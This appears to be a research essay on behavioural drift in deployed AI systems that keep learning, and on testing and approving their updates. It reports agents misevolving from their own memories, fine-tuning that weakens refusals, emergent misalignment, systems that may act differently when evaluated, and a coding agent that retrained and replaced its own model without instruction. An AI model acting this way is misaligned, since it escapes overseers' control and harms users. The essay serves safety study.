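If b is negative, the divergence tends to settle at −a/b. With a = 4 and b = −0.2, for instance, it tends to rise when below 20 and fall when above 20. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the experimenters reminded the model of its goal.

The negative slope is weak evidence by itself, because measurement noise also produces one. An unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. The divergence also stayed within a narrow band, which is better evidence, but the conversations were short. A change that affected GPT-4.1 in the same way wouldn't have shown up. A stable level can also be a bad one, as when a customer simulator settles into partly ignoring its goal.

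### Agents that learn from their own records

Starting a new session clears a drifted context but leaves a drifted memory in place. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model work through three rounds of software problems and write down the strategies it learned. When they then asked it for harmful code, it refused 99.4% of requests without the notes and 54.4% with the notes. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although nobody had attacked the memory. Shao and colleagues tested the agent only with and without these notes, so the result doesn't show whether the lessons themselves weakened its refusals or whether any long text about solving coding problems would have had a similar effect.

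Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9% and cut the attack success rate to 13.1%, but the agent remained much less safe than it had been with no memory.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of memories of past work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had always earned good feedback. They then gave models a new case where the shortcut was wrong. In one, a medical agent with a record of reassuring anxious people told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. No model followed it without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the results show how models respond to a misleading record, not how often one arises.

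In a simulated customer-service job that ran for 100 rounds, an agent's safety scores were steady until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. The scores are coarse because they came from ten questions asked every ten rounds, but a fall this sudden is a problem for any evaluator who expects drift to appear gradually.

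The way an agent organises its work can drift too. When an automatic procedure redesigned a coding agent's workflow to score better on ordinary programming problems, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them. The combining step sometimes favoured the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one.

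### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Training on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They chose the examples either at random or by gradient, which measures how strongly an example pushes the weights to change. They then tested how often attacks succeeded:

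| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| With medium gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Chosen at random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| With the highest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Qwen's VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 with the random examples. The examples with the highest gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, whereas the released models tend to give longer ones. An evaluator checking these examples for dangerous content would have found nothing to remove.

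Bach and colleagues favour the explanation that fine-tuning lets a model return towards its state before safety training, because that training used far less data than the original training on text. If they are right, this is directed drift, since harmless datasets with little in common would all push the model the same way. One result that supports this explanation is that the Qwen model trained on high-gradient examples ended up closer to its pre-safety version than the one trained on medium-gradient examples. The direct evidence on the direction of the weight changes is weaker, because it appeared only in the last layers and in different components of the two models.

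Training on medium-gradient examples also helped when a smaller Qwen model learned four tasks in sequence. Attacks then succeeded 6.0% of the time, compared with 16.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Models that train on data they generate themselves show a similar decline. Shao and colleagues ran one such method for 200 steps and tested safety every ten steps. The scores fell gradually, even though the data contained nothing openly harmful. A later round of safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started.

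### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws and found that the models also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. If a system keeps learning after release, a stream of bad examples in one area could damage its behaviour in others.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models, each fine-tuned on data about medicine, finance or sports, gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of unrelated questions. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes another study of open models in which the rate was well under 1%, though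 about ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

Differences in measurement probably explain part of the disagreement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that the measured rate of misalignment depends on which model grades the answers, what threshold it uses and which questions the evaluator asks. Two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways. A wrong answer can also come from forgetting rather than a change in what the model is inclined to do.

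How easily the effect reverses is also uncertain. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately. Most of this apparent correction depended on the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push the models into and out of misalignment repeatedly.

Bad examples in the context can have the same effect, depending on how they are presented. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), eight bad examples shown as the assistant's previous answers led to misaligned responses about 32% to 34% of the time, compared with about 1% when the same text was shown as documents. A system that stores its own bad answers as examples to follow may therefore be at greater risk than one that only reads bad material.

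*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests stopping training early to avoid misalignment, a remedy developers could build into an update policy. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early worked in most cases and kept over 90% of the gain on the task. It may not always be enough, since in one model it only made the misalignment less visible. Some other fixes leave misalignment that appears only in response to a particular kind of prompt, which a fixed set of test requests may not include.

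### The goblin habit

Researchers set out to produce emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case of spreading behaviour that the company found in its own products. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but the habit grew with later models.

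The cause was a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins, so a Nerdy response was roughly 78 times as likely as any other to mention them. In 76.2% of the training datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

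OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality. But during training, mentions of goblins also increased without that personality, at almost the same relative rate. OpenAI then reused some of the models' answers as training data for later models, which strengthened the habit. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training and mentioned goblins even more often, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding product to suppress these mentions.

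This is an unusually well-documented case of directed drift, with a known cause and a mechanism that repeated, although it occurred across new releases rather than in a single system learning in use. It also shows why counting words isn't enough, since mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Learning from reactions the system has caused

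The goblins spread because models' answers became training data. A feedback loop can also run through users, as when the customer-service agent learned from a rating that its own refund had produced. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a system's output affects what it encounters next, either because people react to it or because the system chooses its own next step, such as calling a tool.

A system rewarded for approval can earn more of it by giving better answers, or by changing who its users are or what they like. Suppose an assistant always gives long answers, but half of its 1,000 users want short ones, so its approval rate is 50%. If 400 of the dissatisfied users leave, the rate rises to 83% (500 of 600), although no answer has improved. An update policy that learns from approval would then favour long answers even more strongly.

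The people who stay may change too. Someone who has an assistant write every difficult email may lose confidence in writing their own, and so may value the assistant more. Recommendation systems have a similar effect, but the evidence for language models is less direct. In the refund experiment, an agent learned from a reaction it caused, but the simulated customers' tastes didn't change. The GPT-4o update shows that training on approval can produce flattery, but it doesn't show that the flattery changed anyone.

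Fixed test requests can't detect this kind of loop, because the change is in the people. A developer could keep some users on a frozen version for several months and compare the two groups' habits, including how often they manage without the assistant. It could also ask people who have used neither version to rate answers from both. If regular users like the new version much more than newcomers do, it may have changed its users or driven some away. Regular users may instead have learned to appreciate something good about it, so the developer would still need to find out why they like it.

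### How a system's values could change

Most of these changes concern habits, opinions or thresholds for refusing. A system's values, meaning the aims it pursues across many situations, could also change after release. This could happen in at least three ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The best-supported explanation for drift is that the system is trained by the work it does. Before release, developers choose the training data and usually finish with safety training. Afterwards, the data comes from whatever job the system does. An agent rewarded for sales could become more manipulative, as some salespeople do. The weakened refusals, the refund agent and emergent misalignment suggest that narrow experience can have wider effects. But they are evidence about behaviour, and a model that refuses less hasn't necessarily acquired a new aim.

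An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. When planning a task, an agent sometimes asks whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and it could ask the same about its larger goals. It might come to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler principle, which the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematisation. A person does this if they start from everyday morality and conclude that only total happiness matters. The new principle could be better than the old values or disastrously worse. A model without memory loses such a conclusion when the session ends, but an agent that keeps notes can act on it for months. The case for this is still mostly theoretical, and researchers disagree about whether agents would question their highest goals at all. Geng and colleagues showed that arguments can change a model's moral answers, but those arguments came from another model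 in a debate, not from the model's own reflection.

Values could also spread from one copy of a system to another, through a shared memory or a weight update that combines what many copies have learned. Values that favour gaining influence might spread most, because an agent that held them would have a reason to pass them on. Informal reports describe chatbot personas persuading users to post prompts that recreate them elsewhere, but this relies on people. Shao and colleagues showed that stored text can change an agent's behaviour, but did not show that a changed agent passes its values to others. If the shared memory is plain text, an agent can easily copy it, but a developer can also search it for signs that values are spreading, which isn't possible when the copies share only weight updates.

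## Reliability over many possible histories

A deployed system has only one history, and the behavior it learns depends on the users and events in that history. If a hundred clinics install the same assistant, the copies will have a hundred different histories and may end up behaving differently. An update policy's reliability is how often it produces acceptable results across the histories, or experience streams, that are likely to occur.

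### What a reliability figure depends on

Written as a probability,

reliability = P(the system is acceptable after n events)

where the system starts from its released state, changes by the update policy U, and meets a history drawn at random from a distribution D. The figure therefore depends on U, D, n and what the evaluator counts as acceptable.

Reliability differs from expected loss because it depends on what counts as "acceptable". Suppose that under one update policy, the assistant in each of the hundred clinics ends up answering 2% of questions wrongly. Under another, 98 assistants make no mistakes and two get everything wrong. The average error is 2% in both cases. If the clinics can tolerate 5% wrong answers, the first policy is 100% reliable and the second is 98% reliable. If they can tolerate only 1%, the first is 0% reliable and the second is still 98% reliable. The definition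 of "acceptable" should also require some learning, because otherwise an assistant that never updates could get a perfect score while giving out last year's opening hours.

The driving study by Li and colleagues shows how much one update method's results can vary with the history. They trained small modules added to Diffusion Planner on the same seven groups of scenarios, with and without replay of stored examples. The deployed model scored 0.823 in closed-loop driving, and the final versions scored as follows:

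| History | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Main order | 0.318 | 0.828 |
| Main order, different random seed | 0.364 | 0.824 |
| Reverse order | 0.776 | 0.786 |

If a final score counts as acceptable when it is no more than 0.05 below the deployed model's, training without replay succeeds in one of the three histories and training with replay succeeds in all three. Replay would look worse if driving had to be acceptable after every update. In the reverse-order history, the damaging "stationary" group comes first, before there are any stored examples to replay. That update raised the planner's average path error on the other six groups by 9.3 metres, and the next update reversed most of the increase.

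Three histories are too few to estimate reliability, and they were not sampled from the conditions a real car would meet. But they show that a comparison based on a single history can mislead. Li and colleagues tested 83 rankings of one training method above another, and only 9 held under both a different seed and the reverse order.

### Two models that answer alike

Tests of the released model can't replace tests over many histories, because two models can give identical answers and still learn differently. A very small example has just two weights:

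answer = w₁ × w₂ × x

Model A has weights 1 and 1, and model B has weights 4 and 0.25. Each pair multiplies to 1, so both models return any number they receive unchanged, and we can't tell them apart by their answers.

Now train both on one example, with input 1 and target 2. The loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. A gradient step changes each weight by the learning rate times the slope of the loss, in the direction that reduces the loss. Both models answer 1, which is 1 too low, so the step is

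new w₁ = w₁ + 0.1 × w₂

new w₂ = w₂ + 0.1 × w₁

| | Weights before | Answer before | Weights after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
| Model B | 4 and 0.25 | 1 | 4.025 and 0.65 | 2.62 |

Model A moves part of the way to the target, while B overshoots it. B's large first weight produces a large change in the second weight and then multiplies that change. If any answer above 2.5 were dangerous, both models would pass every test before release, but B would fail after one update.

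*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, ICML 2026) proves that a model can avoid every forbidden answer before an update and give one after a single gradient step, even if the training examples are harmless. This holds for any set of forbidden answers and any set of training examples, under mild technical conditions. Another model can give identical answers to every question before the update and remain safe after it. A test that looks only at answers before the update therefore can't certify that a model will stay safe, even with unlimited questions. The paper also proves that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a model this way grows with its surplus parameters.

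The theorem proves that such models can exist but doesn't show that they are common. Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of two language models. After one update on 32 harmless examples, the share of safe responses to a standard set of harmful requests fell from 95.4% to 8.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 94.8% to 4.4% for Mistral 7B. The ordinary versions stayed broadly stable, although Mistral's broke down when the step was ten times larger. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that normal training produces this extreme fragility. Gradual weakening is better documented, as in the experiments where fine-tuning on thousands of ordinary instructions made models easier to attack.

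An evaluator can get around the theorem by inspecting the weights, or by applying an update to a copy and testing the copy. But one trial update isn't enough. The fragile Llama model still responded safely to 92.3% of the harmful requests after training on maths problems instead of general instructions, so an evaluator who tried only that update would have approved the model.

### Simulating histories before release

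Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running a learning system through many simulated histories. They consider it infeasible to fully test a general-purpose system after every update if it changes often and differently for each user. Evaluators would instead study the changes in advance, in a controlled environment.

For the clinic's assistant, each history could consist of several thousand simulated patients, some of whom offer mistaken corrections. After every hundred patients, the evaluator would switch off learning, ask a fixed set of questions, record the answers, and switch learning back on. Otherwise the assistant would learn from the test questions. Repeating this with many sets of patients would give an estimate of how often the assistant goes wrong, and when.

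The evaluator can write the inputs in advance to test a particular condition or attack. Simulated patients who react to the assistant's answers are better for finding feedback loops, such as the one through which the customer-service agent learned to grant refunds. Some systems choose their own next step, so the simulation must allow this. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such a system might behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated.

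The simulations also have to be long enough. The refund agent's safety scores collapsed only after round 60, so a 50-round test would have found nothing wrong.

Pacchiardi and colleagues would use the same records to train monitors that forecast change after release. Each record pairs the system's state and its next inputs with its measured behaviour some time later. A monitor trained on enough of these might warn a clinic, in time to intervene, that its assistant is likely to become too permissive within a month. It should also include the uncertainty of its forecast and flag histories that look like deliberate manipulation. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example by Bigelow and colleagues, who used a Bayesian model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context.

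Evaluators can use simulated histories to estimate how often ordinary use leads to failures. But attackers choose their inputs deliberately, so a low failure rate under ordinary use is weak evidence that the system would withstand an attack. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore give monitoring the main role against manipulation.

### Sensitivity to small differences

A monitor can forecast well only if similar systems with similar experiences stay similar. Chaotic systems don't, because tiny differences between them grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Meteorologists know the equations, but they can't measure the atmosphere precisely enough to forecast a particular day months ahead.

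The Lyapunov exponent, Λ, measures the rate of growth. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a difference of size δ reaches size 1 after about

ln(1/δ) / Λ steps

If Λ is 0.1 per update and the evaluator knows the system's state to within 0.001, the forecast fails after about 69 updates. Measuring the state a thousand times more precisely only doubles this to 138. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, that would extend the forecast from two weeks to four.

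The usual exponent is an average over infinite time and infinitely small differences. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that it might miss larger differences that grow rapidly over a short period. An evaluator deciding about the next hundred updates should measure how far copies of the system diverge over those updates.

Language models show some of this sensitivity while generating text. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small change to a model's internal state at first had no visible effect, and the gap between the altered and unaltered runs could shrink. Once the two runs produced different words, they diverged quickly. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) studied an artificial loop in which a model receives a weighted average of its possible next tokens instead of one chosen token. Depending on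 the settings, the loop either repeated itself or became chaotic. For the smallest model, changing how the computer batched the calculations altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones.

These results are weak evidence about update policies. Neither experiment follows a system that learns over weeks, and Jones notes that ordinary text generation is a different system from his loop. Different wording also doesn't necessarily mean different behaviour, since two assistants can phrase every answer differently and still refuse the same requests.

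Even if learning is chaotic, an evaluator may be able to estimate reliability. A climate scientist can say how often it rains in March without knowing whether it will rain on a given day. Similarly, simulations might show that 3% of assistants become too permissive, even if no monitor can predict which ones. That estimate would be enough to decide whether to release the update policy, but a clinic would have to keep testing its own assistant to know whether it had become too permissive.

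### Several stable end states

The second obstacle that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe directly affects reliability estimates. A learning system may have several attractors, which are states it moves towards and stays near. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it, so simulations that all start in similar conditions may find only one.

Imagine an assistant that gives some long answers and some short ones, and whose users come to prefer whichever kind they see more often. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each update square the odds of a long answer:

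| Long answers at the start | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |

If every simulated history starts at 40%, the evaluator will conclude that the assistant always becomes brief. But in a clinic where it starts at 60%, it will become long-winded. Having several end states is a different problem from chaos, since this system has two end states but is predictable except near 50%. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a system can have either problem without the other.

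They think multiple attractors are plausible at every level of learning. A long conversation can lock a model into one way of behaving, stored memories can reinforce themselves, and training can settle in any one of many local minima of the loss. Jones proves that two repeating cycles coexist at one setting of his loop, so at that setting the starting point can determine which cycle the model reaches. Random variation can help a system escape a weak attractor, but users can strengthen one by rewarding the behaviour that goes with it.

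Both obstacles are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Two histories that begin almost identically and then diverge are enough to show that the system is sensitive to small differences, and a single history can reveal a new end state. To rule them out, an evaluator would need to know about every state the system could reach, including those that never came up in simulation.

### Making updates easier to predict

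Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers design systems with these problems in mind. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings two copies closer together whenever they have the same experience. If each update leaves 90% of the previous difference, only about 0.5% remains after 50 updates. Early accidents then matter little, and a forecast stays accurate for longer. But useful lessons fade as well. If only one copy learned about a patient's allergy 50 updates ago, the rule would have removed almost all of that difference.

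Developers can also limit how much experience a system accumulates before they test or reset it. They might let the clinic's assistant learn for 30 days if forecasts are accurate for 40 days. A circuit breaker would pause learning or restore an earlier version when a monitor detects that the system has become hard to predict, but this works only if the monitor reacts in time.

What a system seeks out affects both problems. A system that looks for novelty will visit more states, so evaluators are less likely to overlook an end state, but it becomes more sensitive to small differences. One that avoids surprises is steadier but may settle into a state that is hard to leave.

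These are untested research directions. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to build a general-purpose learning system without these problems, and propose starting with experiments on current products. They also point out that nothing obliges developers to follow any of this advice.

### What 300 clean histories establish

Even a realistic simulation leaves considerable uncertainty about rare failures. If each history independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing none in n histories is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

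upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 histories the bound is 0.99%, or about 1%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run of 300 would occur less than 5% of the time. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures among a million deployed instances. For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n:

| Simulated histories without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures among a million instances at that rate |
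|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the simulations alone can't establish this.

The calculation applies to a million instances that learn separately, such as assistants with private memories. If everyone instead uses one model that learns from all its users, there is only one real history, and a failure rate of 1% means a 1% chance that the failure reaches everybody. The expected number of affected users is the same in both cases, but a developer may be much less willing to accept a 1% chance of failure for all users at once.

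Simulating many histories also takes a lot of computation, especially when the updates change the model's weights. To simulate three weeks at Cursor's pace, a developer would have to run about 100 updates in each history, or 30,000 for 300 histories. Searching for inputs that cause failures may find problems with less computation, but it doesn't measure how often those problems would occur in ordinary use.

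The bound also assumes that the simulated histories are independent and resemble real use. If one language model plays every patient, the same patterns will recur in all 300 histories, which will make them less informative than histories from 300 groups of real patients. If real patients are angrier than the simulated ones, or wrong more often, the true failure rate could be well above 1%. Simulating more of the same patients would tighten the bound but wouldn't correct for these differences.

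### Describing the process and its circumstances

The choice of histories raises the generality problem, which philosophers have discussed for decades. The problem concerns reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *Grounds for trust* (2019), which applies the theory to computer simulations, quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's description of reliability as the tendency of a process "to produce beliefs that are true rather than false". But people can describe the process behind any belief in many ways, some broad and some narrow, and each description may have a different success rate. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had no principled way to choose among these descriptions.

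It arises for the clinic's assistant as soon as a patient corrects it. Say that the clinic reviews 1,000 past corrections and finds that 800 were right:

| Description of the process | Corrections | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a patient's correction | 1,000 | 80% |
| Accepting a correction about opening hours | 750 | 92% |
| Accepting a correction about medicines | 250 | 44% |
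| Accepting this patient's correction this morning | 1 | 0% or 100% |

A correction about medicines made this morning fits three of these descriptions. The broadest makes accepting it look fairly safe, although corrections about medicines are usually wrong. The narrowest covers only this one event, so its success rate is just the event's outcome and doesn't measure reliability.

Definitions of reliability often describe the cases that count only as "appropriate" or "relevant", so someone still has to decide which cases those are. *Beyond transparency* (2025) treats an algorithm's reliability as a propensity rather than a track record, and adopts the philosopher William Alston's phrase "an appropriate range of cases". *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) refers to accuracy over "the relevant set of situations", and warns that reliability in deployment is often lower than accuracy on curated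 test data.

An update policy, unlike a person's way of forming beliefs, can exist as code that determines exactly how the system responds to each event. This removes one source of ambiguity, but the policy's reliability still depends on which events occur. If the assistant saves every correction with the same line of code, that line is right 92% of the time for opening hours and 44% of the time for medicines, so its overall reliability changes with the mix of questions.

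It can also be unclear which code counts as the policy. When the model itself decides what to save, the rule for saving memories is part of the same weights that do its other tasks, so even an exact copy of the weights doesn't isolate the rule. Cursor's training code is easier to identify, but the company's staff also watch the results and amend the rewards. The code alone pushed Composer towards asking too many questions, and the problem was corrected once staff intervened. The code alone and the code with staff oversight differ in reliability, so an evaluator has to say which one a reliability figure describes.

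These difficulties matter less to a developer than to a reliabilist, who needs one description to settle whether a belief is justified. A developer can report results for several. The clinic might allow the assistant to learn opening hours from patients and forbid it to learn about medicines from them. Narrower descriptions require more data. If an evaluator divides 300 clean histories equally among ten types of clinic, each type has 30, and the upper bound rises from 1% for the full set to 9.5% for each type.

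### Guarantees for a region of weights

Another approach avoids sampling histories. If a developer can prove that every setting of the weights within some region is safe, and keeps the weights in that region, the system stays safe whichever history it encounters. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, April 2026) does this for small reinforcement-learning agents.

The method starts with a list of every situation in which some action could be dangerous, together with the safe actions in each. It then calculates how far each weight can move from its original value while the agent still chooses a safe action in every listed situation. These limits form a box around the original weights. Training on a new task proceeds as usual, except that after each step the method moves any weight outside the box back to the nearest edge.

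For example, suppose each weight in the two small models above can move by at most 0.1, and any answer above 1.5 to an input of 1 is unsafe. Model A's highest possible answer is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and B's is 4.1 × 0.35 = 1.435, so both boxes are safe. The gradient step takes B's weights to 4.025 and 0.65. The method then moves the second weight back to 0.35, which lowers the answer from 2.62 to 1.41. Because the calculation uses the weights as well as the answers, the theorem of Bakman and colleagues doesn't rule it out.

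For a real network, Anisimov and colleagues calculate the range of outputs that the whole box could produce. They also test whether the agent's preferred action is safe. If a situation has M safe actions, the agent passes when their combined probability exceeds M/(M + 1). For example, if three safe actions have a combined probability above 75%, at least one of them has a probability above 25%. The unsafe actions share less than 25%, so the most probable action is safe. An agent that fails the test may still prefer a safe action.

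In one experiment, Anisimov and colleagues trained agents to cross a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid without falling into holes, then trained them on a lake with the holes in different places. All the agents learned to cross the new lake. Back on the original lake, those that had trained without restrictions never reached the other side and avoided unsafe moves in only 10% of episodes. A standard method that penalises changes to important weights raised this share to 60%, and the certified box raised it to 100%. In a second game, the agents without the box made no unsafe moves during the test episodes, but they would have chosen a dangerous action in about 7% of the risky situations, which the test episodes alone did not reveal.

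Within its scope, the certificate is much stronger than simulation because it covers every possible training history, including one designed by an attacker. But it guarantees safety only on the original task, so an agent could still fall into a hole on the new lake. It also does not guarantee that the box contains weights that perform well on either task. On the larger eight-by-eight lake, performance on the new task dropped modestly.

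The method would be hard to apply to a language model. It requires a finite list of dangerous situations, and nobody can list every message a patient might send. It also assumes that the system always takes its most probable action, whereas chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. The calculated range of outputs becomes looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the box and leaves the system less room to learn. And because the certificate restricts only the weights, the clinic's assistant could keep its weights inside the box and still save a wrong dose in its memory.

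## Stated rules for admitting updates

Anisimov and colleagues' box is a stated norm, a requirement written down before the update. They set limits on the weights before the new training began, so anyone could check whether an update stayed within them. Most stated norms are less mathematical. A clinic might require that its assistant never give a dose that isn't on the clinic's list of medicines, or that a nurse approve every new version. An evaluator can check an update against either rule without waiting to see how it affects patients.

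Fixing the rule beforehand also makes it harder to explain away a bad result. If a new version of the assistant answers more vaccine questions correctly but fewer allergy questions, a developer who picks the measure after seeing both scores can pick the vaccine score and call the update an improvement.

### Rules about process and rules about behaviour

Some rules govern how a developer makes an update, including the data, the tests, the approval and the means of undoing it. Others govern how the updated system behaves. The clinic might have these:

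| Rule | Type | How an evaluator checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on conversations that a nurse has reviewed | Process | Read the training records |
| Test each new version on 500 questions kept out of training | Process | Read the test logs |
| Keep the last three versions ready to restore | Process | Restore one as a trial |
| Never give a dose missing from the clinic's list | Behaviour | Ask about doses, and monitor answers after release |

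An update can follow every process rule and still produce a model that gives a wrong dose, because the 500 questions may not mention that medicine. An engineer who skips the tests may also install a model that behaves well. Process rules are easier to check because the records are finite, whereas a rule about behaviour covers questions nobody has asked yet. If the new version answers 500 dose questions without an error, its true error rate could still be about 0.6%, by the same calculation as for simulated histories. (A norm can also apply to the change itself, as when an evaluator requires a model's credences to follow Bayes' theorem.)

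Process rules should also specify who may install an update. According to Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), a coding agent assigned to fix an application's wrong answers retrained and replaced the model that ran both the application and the agent, without being told to.

An admission test combines the two types, since it measures behaviour and the developer must run it before every installation. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built one for medical models and tried it on a model that predicts sepsis from hospital records. The original version detected 72.3% of the sepsis cases in a fixed test set. Their rule rejects a new version that detects fewer than 65%. It sends any other version to clinicians for review if that version detects fewer than 66% or falls more than 1.5 percentage points below the original.

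One retrained version detected 70.2% and was sent for review. The system approved the next version even though it detected less, 69.7%, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed reference. Afdideh and colleagues created most of the disturbances themselves to check that the system could reach each type of decision, and they describe the thresholds as illustrative, so the trial is weak evidence that the rule would keep patients safe.

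Rejecting an update leaves the old version in use, and that version may have become unsafe too. A simple pass-or-fail test overlooks this, so the system designed by Afdideh and colleagues issues a separate alarm about the model in use. In the last round, they corrupted the incoming data so badly that the new version detected only 42.8% of cases. The system rejected that version, and it raised the alarm because the released model had failed on the same data. A hospital in that position has no safe version to use and needs a plan for working without the model.

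### Two ways that repeated approvals go wrong

Suppose the clinic accepts a new version if its accuracy is no more than one percentage point below that of the version it replaces. Some margin seems reasonable because test scores vary by chance, and a small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting for a faster model. But if each version is one point worse than the last, ten updates that all follow the rule will lower accuracy from 90% to 80%.

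The clinic has to change the reference model, not enlarge the test set, because even a perfect measurement would show a loss of exactly one point each time. If the clinic compares every version with the original, accuracy can't fall below 89%. But if accuracy has risen to 96%, the same rule allows a single update to take it back to 89%.

Chance causes a different problem. Say that a harmful update has a 5% probability of passing the test. If the developer proposes n harmful updates and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

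1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Harmful updates tested | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a developer would test 20 updates in about four days, though presumably few of them would be harmful. To keep the chance of admitting any of 20 harmful updates at 5%, the clinic would have to cut the chance of admitting each one to about 0.26%. It can do this by demanding stronger evidence, but then it must collect more test data or reject more helpful updates.

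### The bio-creep simulations

Drug regulators faced the first problem long before AI developers did. In a non-inferiority trial, a company tries to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the comparison for the next, the approved drugs can gradually get worse. Statisticians call this bio-creep.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They measured each version by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). They counted an update as acceptable if it was no more than five points worse on either measure and better on at least one. They compared several approval policies, including two simple ones, one that tests each update against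 the original version and one that tests it against the latest approved version.

In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Any single update was acceptable, but every two of them left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. These are the average specificities of the final versions:

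| Approval policy | Steady deterioration | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.712 |
| Test against the original | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Test against the latest approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Test against all approved versions, with an error limit | 0.781 | 0.799 |

Testing against the latest version allowed about nine updates during the steady deterioration, and both measures fell by about seven points. The same policy did best when the proposals rose and fell, because its standard rose with the model. Testing against the original did nearly no harm in the first simulation but performed poorly in the second, where the original was so weak that versions much worse than the current one could still pass. So a developer who doesn't know which kind of proposals to expect can't rely on either policy.

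The policy in the last row did well in both simulations. It requires a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, which prevents a series of small losses. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this allowance until it leaves the window. If the policy divides the allowance equally among 15 tests, a bad update has about a 1.3% chance of passing each one. Feng and colleagues also tried a variant that gains extra allowance whenever a new version proves better than the previous benchmark, with almost identical results in these simulations.

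The strict policy delays good updates. When the developer kept retraining the same model on data from more patients, the final specificity was 0.954 under the strict policy and 0.958 when every update went through. The average specificity over the whole run fell further behind, at 0.858 compared with 0.928, because patients waited longer for each improvement.

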